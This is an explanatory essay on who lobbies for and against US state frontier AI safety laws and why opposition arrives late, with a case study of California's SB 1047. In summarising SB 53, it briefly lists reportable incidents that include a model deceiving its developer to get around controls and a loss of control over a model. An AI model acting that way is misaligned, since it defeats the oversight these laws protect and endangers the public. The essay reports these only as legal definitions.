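# Who Mobilizes over Frontier AI Safety Laws, and Why Opposition Often Arrives Late

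## Frontier AI bills and the people they affect

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent rare but very large disasters. By late 2026, three US states had enacted one: California (SB 53, September 2025), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, December 2025), and Illinois (SB 315, July 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found that all three share the same core template (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union regulates the same class of models through its AI Act.

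A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Legislators usually define it by the computing power or money used to train it, or by the developer's revenue. A catastrophic-risk rule is a legal duty that targets rare, very large harms such as mass casualties. Laws against biased hiring software or deepfakes address everyday harms, so they fall outside the term. Frontier laws are also unusual in regulating the developers of the models themselves. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, contrasted SB 53, which regulates developers, with bills that regulate "deployers", the businesses that put AI tools in front of customers.

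### What the laws require

The central duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a published safety plan. A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", post it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them, what it does to reduce the risk before release, whether it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work) from theft, and how it would handle an accident. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. A company can therefore comply with a thin plan, and it has some reason to keep its promises modest because breaking its own plan exposes it to a fine.

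The law addresses testing through disclosure requirements. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Every three months by default, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses only in-house.

California requires developers to report four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception, outside a test, to get around its developer's controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours and omits the whistleblower protections that California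 gives to employees who report dangers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois includes those protections and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, was the first state to require independent audits.

Enforcement is fairly mild. All three states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, according to DLA Piper (2026). The state attorney general is responsible for seeking penalties, although California employees can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California can fine a company for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow its own plan, but not for causing a disaster. SB 1047, the best-known bill of this type, went further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 California bill, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and penalties for actual harm.

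SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report on each one, report incidents, and follow whistleblower rules. Heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

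The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations unexpectedly objected that the revenue threshold exempted small but dangerous developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The objection had merit, and an expert group convened by Newsom had already raised it. The Legislature kept the threshold but acknowledged in the text that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it told the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The threshold also has a political effect, because it spares nearly every startup from serious legal duties.

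### Who pays and who gains

Political scientists call an interest concentrated when a few people each have a large stake, and diffuse when many people each have a small one. Frontier AI laws are a nearly pure case of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. The accounting firm KPMG, in *State AI Safety Laws*, judged that only a few companies and models currently meet the thresholds. Those companies bear the costs, while everyone shares the benefit of a somewhat lower chance of a rare disaster.

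The benefit of a frontier AI law can be small for each person. Suppose, for illustration, that a law cuts the chance of a billion-dollar accident in California by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $10 million, or about 25 cents for each of the state's 39 million residents, and few people would write to a legislator over that amount. Real catastrophes could be far worse, and the value of lives can't be reduced to money, but even a much larger benefit would be small per resident. People also can't point to a disaster that didn't happen.

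SB 53's $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million line, so the fine can hardly be what worries developers. The business groups that objected to the bill wrote more about trade secrets, the security of information companies give the state, and vague whistleblower standards. SB 1047 proposed a larger penalty for a first offense, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or at most $10 million for a $100 million training run. How hard a developer fights is therefore likely to depend on the kind of bill it faces.

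Developers also disagree with one another. Anthropic, one of the covered companies, supported SB 53 in a letter to the Legislature. It argued that leading laboratories already published safety plans but that competition could tempt them to cut back, so a legal duty on all of them would keep conditions equal. A mandate adds little work for a company that already does what it requires, and it also binds that company's rivals.

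Outside that small group the stakes are indirect. Investors have no duties under SB 53, but they own shares in companies that do, or in ones that hope to grow past the threshold. Startups that build products on another company's model worry about how a law would affect that model. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an account of the SB 1047 debate for the Carnegie Endowment, Kohler (2024) reported the argument that few would build on a model whose maker had to be able to shut it down. Developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download and modify, loosely called open-source developers, share that worry and also fear having to answer for what strangers do with copies they cannot control. All of these people can be latent opponents, meaning people or firms that have not yet acted but would be hurt by a bill, or believe they would.

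Academics are on both sides. Some oppose the bills because their research depends on open models, while others support them because they think the catastrophic risks are real and urgent. Legislators can also offer universities benefits. New York exempted university research, and SB 53 included a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably housed within the University of California, which registered its support for the bill. Unions also had reasons to support SB 53, which strengthened employee protections and reserved three seats for labor on the body that would plan the cluster.

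That leaves the nonprofits that work on AI safety full time. Their donors and staff have in effect solved the 25-cent problem, because they care about the risk far more than an average resident does. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53. In Sacramento, a sponsor is an outside organization that promotes a bill, not the legislator who authors it. The committee staff's list of positions from September 2025 has 56 names in support, three of them variants of Encode, and nine opposed outright or unless amended. All nine are business groups, and no frontier developer is listed among them by name. A trade association, which is a standing organization that lobbies for many firms in an industry, lets a member object without signing anything.

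### From introduction to signature

A US state bill has to win a series of separate votes, and losing any one of them can stop it. A stage at which one committee, chamber or official can stop a bill is called a veto point. The details vary by state, but California, where the most contested frontier AI bills began, follows the usual order.

After a senator or Assembly member introduces a bill, the Legislature normally has to wait 30 days before acting on it, according to the California Energy Commission's guide to the process. A rules committee assigns the bill to one or more policy committees, which hear testimony, propose amendments and vote. If the bill would cost the state money, it goes next to the appropriations committee. The full chamber then votes, and most bills need a simple majority to pass. The second chamber repeats the sequence. If it changes the text, the first chamber must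 agree to the changes, a step called concurrence, or send the bill to a joint conference committee. The governor decides last. A bill that costs the state money and changes in the second chamber therefore faces at least eight decisions, four of them in committee.

California's two appropriations committees each set costly bills aside on a "suspense file" and, twice a year, decide on them all in one rapid hearing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* set the threshold at $50,000 a year from the state's general fund, which frontier bills can easily cross because they give new work to the attorney general and other state offices. CalMatters (2026) reported that in May 2026 the committees killed 90 of 332 Senate bills and 169 of 637 Assembly bills, about a quarter in each house. Lawmakers make these choices in secret before the hearing, and the California Budget & Policy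 Center observes that the chairs typically do not explain them. The procedure is officially meant to save money, but a chair can also use it to quietly kill a controversial bill.

Once a bill passes, California's governor can sign it, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. He has about a month to decide on bills that pass in the last days of the session, according to CalMatters, and during that month all the lobbying is directed at him. Newsom vetoed 123 of the 917 bills he received in 2025, or 13.4 percent, according to Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions*. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but no California Legislature has done that since 1979, according to CalMatters (2024), so in practice a veto is final. New York's governor can also sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, according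 to the privacy association IAPP, and the amendment brought it close to California's law.

Opponents can also seek relief at the federal level. Federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

It is hard to tell how much industry is responsible for bills stalling in legislatures. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) sorted 386 state AI bills from 2025 by the characteristics of the states. They found four patterns associated with bills not passing, one of which was high income combined with a Democratic-leaning electorate. They suggested that powerful technology companies in such states persuade legislators to slow bills down. They rightly call this speculation, since their data describe states and don't cover lobbying.

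### Where positions go on record

An organization usually takes a formal position on a California bill by sending a letter to the committee that will hear it, or by speaking briefly at the hearing. Committee staff then write an analysis that typically lists supporters and opponents. The letters are public records, but the Legislature does not post them. CalMatters (2026) found that anyone who wants them has to ask bill by bill, in a legislature that handles more than 2,000 bills a year. California Insider's *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options* reports that two Assembly members proposed bills in 2026 to put the letters online, and both failed.

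That leaves the lists in the analyses, which are incomplete. The Senate Environmental Quality Committee tells groups in *Letters of Support and Opposition* that it will not list conditional positions, while the Senate Labor and Public Employment Committee counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition under its *Letter Policy*. AI bills would not obviously go to either committee, but the difference means that a trade association whose view never changed could be listed as an opponent in one analysis and be missing from the next. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff list no positions, so the record is blank at the fiscal stage. Lists can also be out of date. The SB 53 analysis includes a warning that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after amendments the week before.

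Much of the influence is never put in a letter. "There's a lot of influencing that happens in the shadows," former state senator Steve Glazer told CalMatters. Outside lobbying is deliberately public and works through open letters, the press, advertising and voters, while ordinary lobbying relies on private contact with lawmakers. The most expensive form of outside lobbying is spending by super PACs, US campaign committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

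In several of the main fights over frontier bills, SB 1047 above all, many opponents seem to have appeared near the end, after the bill had cleared most of its committees. This timing is puzzling because the firms with the most to lose are few and rich, and they already belong to associations with lobbyists in the state capital. They can read a bill on the day it is introduced, and a bill is easiest to stop in an early committee, out of public view. The people who gain are numerous and mostly unaware that the bill exists. These conditions should lead opponents to organize first and supporters late, if ever.

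A group mobilizes when it goes from having an interest in a bill to spending money, time or reputation on it. Counter-mobilization is organizing because the other side has organized or succeeded. Counteractive lobbying is lobbying a legislator to cancel an opposing group's influence. Lateness can be compared across bills with different calendars by using a timing share, which is the number of days from a bill's introduction to a group's first public position, divided by the number of days from introduction to the final decision. If a governor vetoes a bill 240 days after its introduction and an investor first speaks against it on day 180, the investor's timing share is 0.75. Because the measure counts only public positions, the share would still be 0.75 if the investor had met privately with the governor's staff on day 10.

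## Why groups organize and why opponents may wait

### From a threat to an organization

Political scientists once assumed that people organize when something threatens an interest they share. David Truman made the best-known version of this argument in *The Governmental Process* (1951). In his account, an economic or political change disturbs people's lives, the people it hurts talk to one another, and if they care enough they form an association. That association disturbs other people, who organize in response, and this repeats until the system settles down. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, summarized this as competitive mobilization.

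Truman's disturbance theory fits the broad order of events for frontier AI bills. Nonprofits worried about AI bring a bill to a legislator, and the bill alarms developers and investors. But the theory doesn't explain a long delay. If a threat is enough to make people organize, a well-informed company should object within weeks of a bill's introduction.

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) showed why a shared interest may not be enough to make a group organize. He defined a collective good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. The defeat of a bill is a collective good for everyone the bill would have hurt, including those who did nothing to defeat it. Each member would like the others to contribute, and a member who benefits without contributing is a free rider.

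Olson put the condition for action into an inequality. Let V_g be the value of the good to the whole group, F_i the fraction of that value that goes to member i, and C the cost of obtaining it. Member i has reason to pay the entire cost alone if

F_i > C / V_g

Member i's own gain, V_i, equals F_i × V_g, so the condition F_i > C / V_g is the same as V_i > C, but the longer form shows the effect of group size more clearly. Suppose the good is worth a hundred times what it costs, so that C / V_g is 0.01. A member who gets a tenth of the benefit will buy it without help. If a thousand members share the benefit equally, each one's fraction is 0.001, and nobody will buy it even though the group would gain.

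Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the group's goal to pay its full cost alone. In an "intermediate" group no member gains that much, but there are few enough members to notice who is shirking, so they may or may not strike a deal. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Olson concluded that a latent group will do nothing unless somebody coerces its members or offers them selective incentives, meaning rewards that only contributors receive. Because "latent" here refers to a group's size, it does not describe a single rich company that could oppose a law but has yet to act.

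For a catastrophic-risk bill, Olson's logic implies weak support and quick opposition. California's residents, with perhaps 25 cents each at stake, are a latent group. The covered developers are few, so they should be a privileged or intermediate group. Olson also noted that an existing organization has already done the work of organizing, so a trade association should act before any new coalition does. The member with the largest stake contributes first, and the smaller members then have little reason to add anything. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and by this logic the biggest developers will carry most of the burden.

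A company that lobbies for an amendment only it can use gets the whole benefit (F_i = 1), so no other company can free ride on its effort. We should therefore expect individual companies to be quicker to seek narrow changes than to lead a fight against the whole bill.

Even rich firms often stay out of politics. *Why Do Organized Interests Lobby?* (Lowery 2005) reports that fewer than 0.5% of California's nearly 50,000 manufacturers registered to lobby the state legislature in 1997. Microsoft did not lobby until the mid-1990s. After the Justice Department pursued it as a monopolist, its lobbying spending reached $2.12 million in 1998 and $6.36 million in 2000. Microsoft could have afforded to lobby earlier, but it had not faced a large enough threat.

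Olson's logic explains supporters less well, because it implies that groups working for the general public should barely exist. Walker surveyed national associations in 1980 and 1981 and received 564 usable responses. Among citizen groups, which anyone can join regardless of occupation, 89 percent had received outside money to get started, compared with 34 percent of groups from the profit-making sector. Selective incentives explained little, since citizen groups drew only about 1 percent of their revenue from insurance commissions and direct services. The money came from patrons such as foundations, which had helped to start 39 percent of the citizen groups founded after 1945, up from 17 percent of the older ones. Wealthy individuals were the patrons most willing to back an untested group.

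Walker's survey could reach only groups that had survived, so it may overstate how many founders find a patron. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* used a survey of founders and found that most public interest groups did not form at a patron's request. It gave more credit to independent organizers. Both findings can be true, because a founder can come up with the idea independently and still need a donor's money to start.

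If Walker is right, the timing of support for a catastrophic-risk bill depends more on donors than on the bill. A funded safety group already has staff when a legislator looks for a proposal, and it may have written the proposal. Concentrated interests would then lack the head start that Olson's theory predicts.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson distinguished four types of politics by how widely a policy's costs and benefits are spread.

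| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: an advocate must rouse the public against organized opponents |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics: the beneficiaries organize and hardly anyone resists | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organize, so broad opinion decides |

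A catastrophic-risk bill mostly fits what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. He thought such laws were hard to pass because opponents have strong reason to fight from the start, while beneficiaries have almost no reason to fight for them. They pass when a skilled advocate, in or out of office, speaks for the public, often after a scandal or an accident. Advocates of frontier AI laws have a harder job than car-safety campaigners did, because they are trying to prevent a disaster that has not happened yet.

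Real bills also mix the types. The computing cluster and the labor seats in SB 53 brought some client politics into an entrepreneurial bill, and a developer that wants the law to bind its rivals also stands to gain a concentrated benefit. Such additions can build a coalition, but they do not explain why opponents would be late. Wilson and Olson both imply that the firms bearing the costs should mobilize first.

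### Lobbying against an opponent

An organized group still has to choose when to fight and whether to do it in public. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, called strategy the heart of politics. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he compared a political conflict to a fight that draws a crowd. The spectators greatly outnumber the fighters and are never really neutral, so the outcome depends on how many of them join in, and on which side. He wrote that a forecast based on the strength of the original contestants was "likely to be fatuous".

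The losing side therefore has a reason to widen the conflict, while the winning side has a reason to keep it private. On this view, companies that expect a committee to stop a bill would avoid the newspapers. If private lobbying failed, they would turn to open letters and press campaigns and recruit people who had no part in the original dispute. A burst of public opposition near the end is then evidence that the opponents were losing, not that they had only just noticed the bill. Supporters of an obscure bill have a reason to seek publicity early, since a bill that nobody cares about tends to die.

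Studies of Congress repeatedly found that lobbyists spent most of their effort on legislators who already agreed with them. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, proposed an explanation. In their model, a legislator leans one way but is unsure which vote is right, and two opposed groups can each pay to gather and present information. The group the legislator already favors has no reason to spend anything unless its opponent lobbies. The opponent has a reason to lobby because it will otherwise lose the vote, and the favored group then has to respond. On this account, groups lobby legislators who already agree with them to counteract the other side's influence.

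Austen-Smith and Wright tested the model on the fight over Robert Bork's 1987 Supreme Court nomination, which the Senate rejected. They used data on which groups lobbied each senator. As the model implied, groups tended to lobby a friendly senator when opposing groups were lobbying that senator too.

Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech criticized both the theory and the Bork evidence in *The Multiple Ambiguities of "Counteractive Lobbying"* (1996). Austen-Smith and Wright defended their model and their reading of the data in *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying* (1996), and Baumgartner and Leech replied again that year in *Good Theories Deserve Good Data*. Groups can have other reasons to lobby friendly legislators. In later models, which *Lobbying and Democracy* summarizes, these legislators pass a group's information to their colleagues.

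Critics have a strong case against the model's finer predictions. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) points out that the model implies groups will ignore their firmest allies and lobby undecided legislators hardest. Most of the evidence shows lobbyists instead concentrating on allies and contacting undecided members infrequently. *The Structure of Opposition in Public Policy Debate* (Hojnacki, 2004) notes that Austen-Smith and Wright measured opposition by the number of opposing groups, which can mislead. About 25 organizations took an active part in the US abortion debates Hojnacki examined, and tax cuts drew more than twice as many, though few people would call tax cuts the more bitter subject. A confirmation vote is also an unusual test of the model, because nobody can amend a nominee.

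The broader idea that lobbying by one side provokes lobbying by the other has held up better. *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Solowiej and Collins 2009) found strong support for it in the briefs that outside groups filed with the court from 1953 to 2001. *Informational Lobbying and Counter-lobbying over Budgets* (Cameron and de Figueiredo) modeled competing lobbies and found the predicted patterns in the spending of 590 firms and unions in 12 states.

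Counteractive lobbying is the first good reason for opponents of a frontier AI bill to be late. Because the default is no new law, a developer that believes the committee chair or the governor already leans its way can save its money until supporters make headway. The theory predicts that opponents will appear after supporters have visibly changed somebody's mind, and that they will go to the same offices the supporters visited.

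Hall and Deardorff's own theory starts from the fact that influencing a bill takes effort, while legislators and their staff have little time and care about many issues. Lobbyists help those who already agree with them by supplying policy analysis, political intelligence and labor, which Hall and Deardorff compared to a matching grant. This help lets legislators do more but does not change their opinions. The theory explains why lobbyists focus on allies, and why legislators welcome nonprofits that have no campaign money to give. Hall and Deardorff contrasted it with the idea that groups buy votes, for which the evidence is weak. One of the more careful estimates put the extra contributions that bought votes on the 1985 farm bill at only $180.

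On the subsidy view, supporters of a catastrophic-risk bill have to come early because its author needs draft language, expert witnesses and answers to objections from the start. California's system of outside sponsors looks much like such a subsidy. Opponents also need a legislator to assist. If no legislator wants to lead the fight against the bill, opponents may look weaker than they are until it reaches an official who will listen. When they do have an ally, they help through memos and suggested amendments, which never appear in a committee's list of positions.

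Hall and Deardorff accepted that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but thought the conditions for this were fairly uncommon. Those conditions probably exist when an undecided governor has a month to sign or veto a controversial bill.

### When lawmakers move first

Groups also become active in Washington in large part because the government is already active on their issue, according to *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005), which analyzed more than 45,000 lobbying registrations from 1996 to 2000. *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2011) extended the data to 2003, across 56 issue areas, and found that the number of congressional hearings on a subject affected the number of lobbyists more than federal spending on it did. This suggests that the prospect of new rules draws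 more groups than federal money does.

Baumgartner and colleagues explained the pattern with a second collective action problem. A group that has overcome free riding still has to choose which bills to work on, and its effort is wasted if nobody else takes up the bill. More than 8,000 new bills enter each two-year Congress, and about 400 become law. A hearing publicly signals that Congress may act on a subject, which lowers the risk of wasted effort for every group. A few groups may push for action early, but many wait until it looks likely.

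Lobbying is concentrated on a small share of issues. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, Baumgartner and Leech (2001) took a random sample of 137 federal issues and found that the median issue involved 15 groups, while eight involved more than 300. The top 5 percent of issues accounted for over 45 percent of the lobbying, and the bottom half for less than 3 percent. A frontier AI bill could start out with little lobbying and become one of the most heavily lobbied issues within a single session.

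These studies count the groups or lobbyists active in an issue area or on a single issue, so they reveal little about when a particular company takes up a particular bill. They also concern Washington, while the best-known frontier AI bills have come from the states. Still, they add the chance that a bill will pass, which Olson's inequality leaves out.

### A rule for when to act

These ideas fit into one condition. Let q be the chance that a bill becomes law, L the loss it would cause a group, d the share of that chance the group can remove by lobbying, and C the cost of lobbying. If the group does nothing, its expected loss is q × L. If it lobbies, the chance of passage falls to (1 − d) × q, and its expected loss falls in proportion. The difference between the two is what lobbying is worth, so the group acts when

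d × q × L > C

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule produces delay. A developer expects a bill to cost it $20 million. The developer could cut the bill's chance of passing by a fifth with a $500,000 campaign. A trade association with lobbyists already in the capital could achieve the same cut for $50,000.

| Chance of passage (q) | Value of acting (d × q × L) | Developer, C = $0.5m | Trade association, C = $0.05m |
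|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.2m | Stays quiet | Acts |
| 12.5% | $0.5m | Breaks even | Acts |
| 30% | $1.2m | Acts | Acts |

When the bill's odds of passing are 5 percent, the developer stays quiet, even though it has read the bill and knows exactly what it would lose. It acts once the odds pass 12.5 percent. The association acts on the first day because its threshold is 1.25 percent.

Here, a group's type in Olson's classification depends on the bill's progress. Suppose ten such developers would each lose $20 million if the bill passed, and a $0.5 million campaign would cut its chance of passing by a fifth. When that chance is 5 percent, the campaign is worth $2 million to the ten together but only $0.2 million to each, so none would pay for it alone. They are an intermediate group. Once the chance rises above 12.5 percent, the campaign is worth more than $0.5 million to each developer, so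 any one of them would gain enough to pay for it alone. The group is then privileged, even though its membership hasn't changed.

The 5 percent figure is realistic for Congress, where about 400 of 8,000 bills become law. It looks too low for California, where roughly 800 of more than 2,000 bills became law in 2025, or about a third. At those odds, the developer in the example should act immediately. A low chance of passage can explain late opposition in Sacramento only if companies thought a frontier bill was much less likely to pass than an ordinary one, or if they had less at stake or faced higher campaign costs than the example assumes. The first condition is plausible because many ordinary bills are uncontroversial, but it needs evidence from each case.

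The rule also ignores that a group can usually wait. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bill has a 40 percent chance of surviving its committees and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of becoming law. Its overall chance of becoming law is 20 percent, high enough under the rule for the developer to act. Lobbying at once is worth $0.8 million and costs $0.5 million, for a net gain of $0.3 million. If the developer waits and the bill dies in committee, it spends nothing. If the bill survives, lobbying is worth $2 million, or $1.5 million after the cost. Since the bill has a 40 percent chance of surviving, waiting is worth $0.6 million on average, twice as much as acting at once.

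The drawback of waiting is that a settled text is harder to change. Legislators who have voted for a bill don't like to reverse themselves, and its author may have promised other groups that certain clauses will stay. In the example, the developer can cut the bill's chances by 20 percent before the committee stage. Waiting is still the better choice if it can cut them by at least 12.5 percent afterward, but if it can cut them by only 10 percent, it should start early.

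How quickly a group's influence declines probably depends on what it wants. A company that wants a different definition or a smaller fine needs a committee to amend the text, which gets harder every week. A company that wants no law at all has to win at only one veto point, and the last one, the governor, works as well as the first. Groups that would reject the bill in any form therefore lose the least by waiting.

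The rule leaves out several other things. The loss L is a guess, and amendments change it. The share d depends on what other groups are doing, since a tenth opponent may add little or may be the one that attracts news coverage. C includes reputation as well as money. A company that advertises its concern for safety may greatly damage its reputation by opposing a safety bill under its own name, which gives it another reason to let an association do it. Academics and open-source developers may act on principle, so a dollar figure for L does not fit them well.

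The rule has to be different for supporters, because they can't wait, as opponents can, to see whether a bill survives. A bill needs backers to exist at all, so the groups that want one have to spend resources on it before anyone can estimate its odds.

### Why opponents might come late

*Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* (2019) reviewed published tests and found that theories' predictions fit the data just over half the time, and that few articles tested competing theories together. That is a reason to set out what evidence would support each explanation of late opposition before looking at any bill.

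1. Low odds of passage. The opponents understand the bill but expect it to die. They should appear soon after an event that raises its chances, such as a floor vote or its release from the suspense file. A bill that has the legislative leadership behind it from the start should draw early opposition.

2. Divided attention. A company may have hundreds of bills to watch and few people to watch them. Among companies with similar stakes, those with permanent staff in the capital should come earlier than those without. New opponents should follow press coverage more closely than they follow votes, and some should admit that they had only just heard of the bill.

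3. Reliance on trade associations. Members leave the work to an organization they already pay for. The associations should be on record in the first committee while their members appear late or never, and the members' arguments should resemble the associations' earlier letters.

4. Misjudged or newly learned stakes. A startup assumes that a bill covers only giant companies, and then an amendment or a widely read critique persuades it otherwise. Late opponents should cite particular clauses, and their arrival should follow the amendment or the critique even if the bill's odds have not moved. People with indirect stakes, such as investors and users of open models, should be the latest. Some will be wrong about what the bill does, so factual errors in their letters would also count as evidence.

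5. Reaction to the other side. Opponents answer the supporters' campaign, as Truman's waves and counteractive lobbying both imply. Their public statements should follow endorsements, polls or open letters in favor of the bill. If the supporters keep quiet, the opponents should keep quiet too, even while the bill advances.

6. The ease of lobbying one final decision-maker. Persuading a governor takes one campaign, while stopping a bill on the floor of the California Senate means winning over half of 40 members. Late letters should go to the governor and ask for a veto, and few should propose amendments. Political systems in which no single official can kill a finished law should see less late opposition.

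7. An illusion. The opponents were there all along, but they worked in private and nobody reported it. Lobbying disclosures, emails released under public-records laws, or early amendments that match a company's known wishes should then show contact long before the first public statement.

The explanations overlap, and dates alone often won't distinguish them. A floor vote raises a bill's odds of passing and also puts it in the news, so a company that appears a week later fits both the first and second explanations. What the company asks for, whom it asks, and how similar companies that never appeared behaved can help distinguish them.

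Studying only well-known fights can also make opposition seem to arrive later than it does across all bills. If opponents kill a bill in its first committee, few people outside the legislature hear of it or write about it. The bills that become famous got through the early stages, partly because early opposition was weak or unsuccessful.

The timing share puts these comparisons on a common scale, from 0 at a bill's introduction to 1 at the final decision. Public positions include testimony, open letters, press statements and letters that appear in a committee analysis. An association and its members need separate entries. If the association's share is 0.15 and its members' shares are around 0.8, the members were probably silent early on because they had delegated to the association.

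The measure misses private contact and has two other weaknesses. First, its denominator depends on how long the bill stays alive. A group that speaks on day 30 has a share of 0.5 if a committee kills the bill on day 60, but 0.125 if the governor vetoes it on day 240. It is therefore safest to compare shares among bills that reached the same stage. Second, a group that never takes a position has no timing share, and scoring it as 1 would mix it with groups that took one late.

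## California's SB 1047, February to mid-June 2024: sponsors and trade associations

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it 235 days later, on September 29. Investors, startup founders and many academics joined the fight only in its second half, but nine trade associations were on record against the bill before any committee had voted on it. They still lost nearly every vote in the Senate.

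### Where the bill came from

*The New York Times* reported that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where young researchers, founders and activists argued about AI's future. The blog Astral Codex Ten repeats that report, but its author backed the bill and drew on anonymous sources among its supporters, so its account of the bill's opponents should be read with some caution. Wiener told the first committee hearing that the work with interested groups had taken a year, and he thanked the committee's staff for help that he thought had begun before the bill existed. Supporters therefore had a long head start, as Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory would predict.

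Three groups with different aims sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of a San Francisco research nonprofit founded by AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, wanted the safety duties and warned that the next generation of models might have dangerous new abilities. Encode Justice is a youth organization that Sneha Revanur started in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose. Revanur, then 19, testified that society had failed to rein in social media and that a handful of companies were now reshaping her generation's future without its consent.

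Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic group, had a different complaint, which was that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the cloud computing and the large models that everyone else needed, and could favor the businesses they owned. It wanted cloud companies and model developers to publish their prices and stop discriminating among customers, and it wanted a public computing cluster, CalCompute. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group came up with CalCompute, and somebody apparently struck a deal to merge its proposals with those of the safety groups. When the Senate passed the bill in May, Economic Security California Action (2024) put the cluster at the top of its press release.

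Combining CalCompute with safety rules in one bill won it supporters who were not particularly concerned about catastrophic risks. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association that opposed the bill, praised CalCompute.

### What the early text required

The first hearing considered the March 20 version of the bill, which staff explained in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any others that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks. Wiener said no existing model was that large.

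Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability or would come close to having one, with a margin for safety and allowing for changes that other people might make later. A hazardous capability was the ability to make one of four harms significantly easier to cause:

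- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million in damage
- at least $500 million in damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

A developer that could rule these out certified this, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that couldn't was still allowed to train the model, but had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, follow government guidance and industry best practice, and write and carry out a testing plan. It had to test again after training, and could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of helping someone cause one of the listed harms. Operators of large computing clusters had to check the identity of any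 customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A court could order the developer to delete the model, but only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### The two lists

Committee staff listed the bill's supporters and opponents for the Judiciary hearing on April 2. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) does the same for the June 18 hearing. The table sorts the organizations by type. A few could go in a different row because some of the small companies are obscure, but no reasonable sorting would change the overall pattern.

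| Position and type | April 2 | June 18 |
|---|---|---|
| **Support** | **41** | **39** |
| AI safety and AI policy nonprofits, research groups and student groups | 17 | 14 |
| Companies, mostly small technology firms | 18 | 17 |
| Investors | 3 | 3 |
| Unions, universities and other advocacy groups | 3 | 5 |
| **Support if amended** | **0** | **2** |
| **Oppose** | **9** | **19** |
| Technology trade associations | 4 | 6 |
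| Other business associations | 5 | 11 |
| Individual companies | 0 | 2 |
| **Oppose unless amended** | **0** | **2** |

Neither list includes a leading AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft, although the bill was written with companies like them in mind. No venture capital firm opposed the bill by name. Two small ones, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, supported it from the start, so at least some investors knew about the bill by March.

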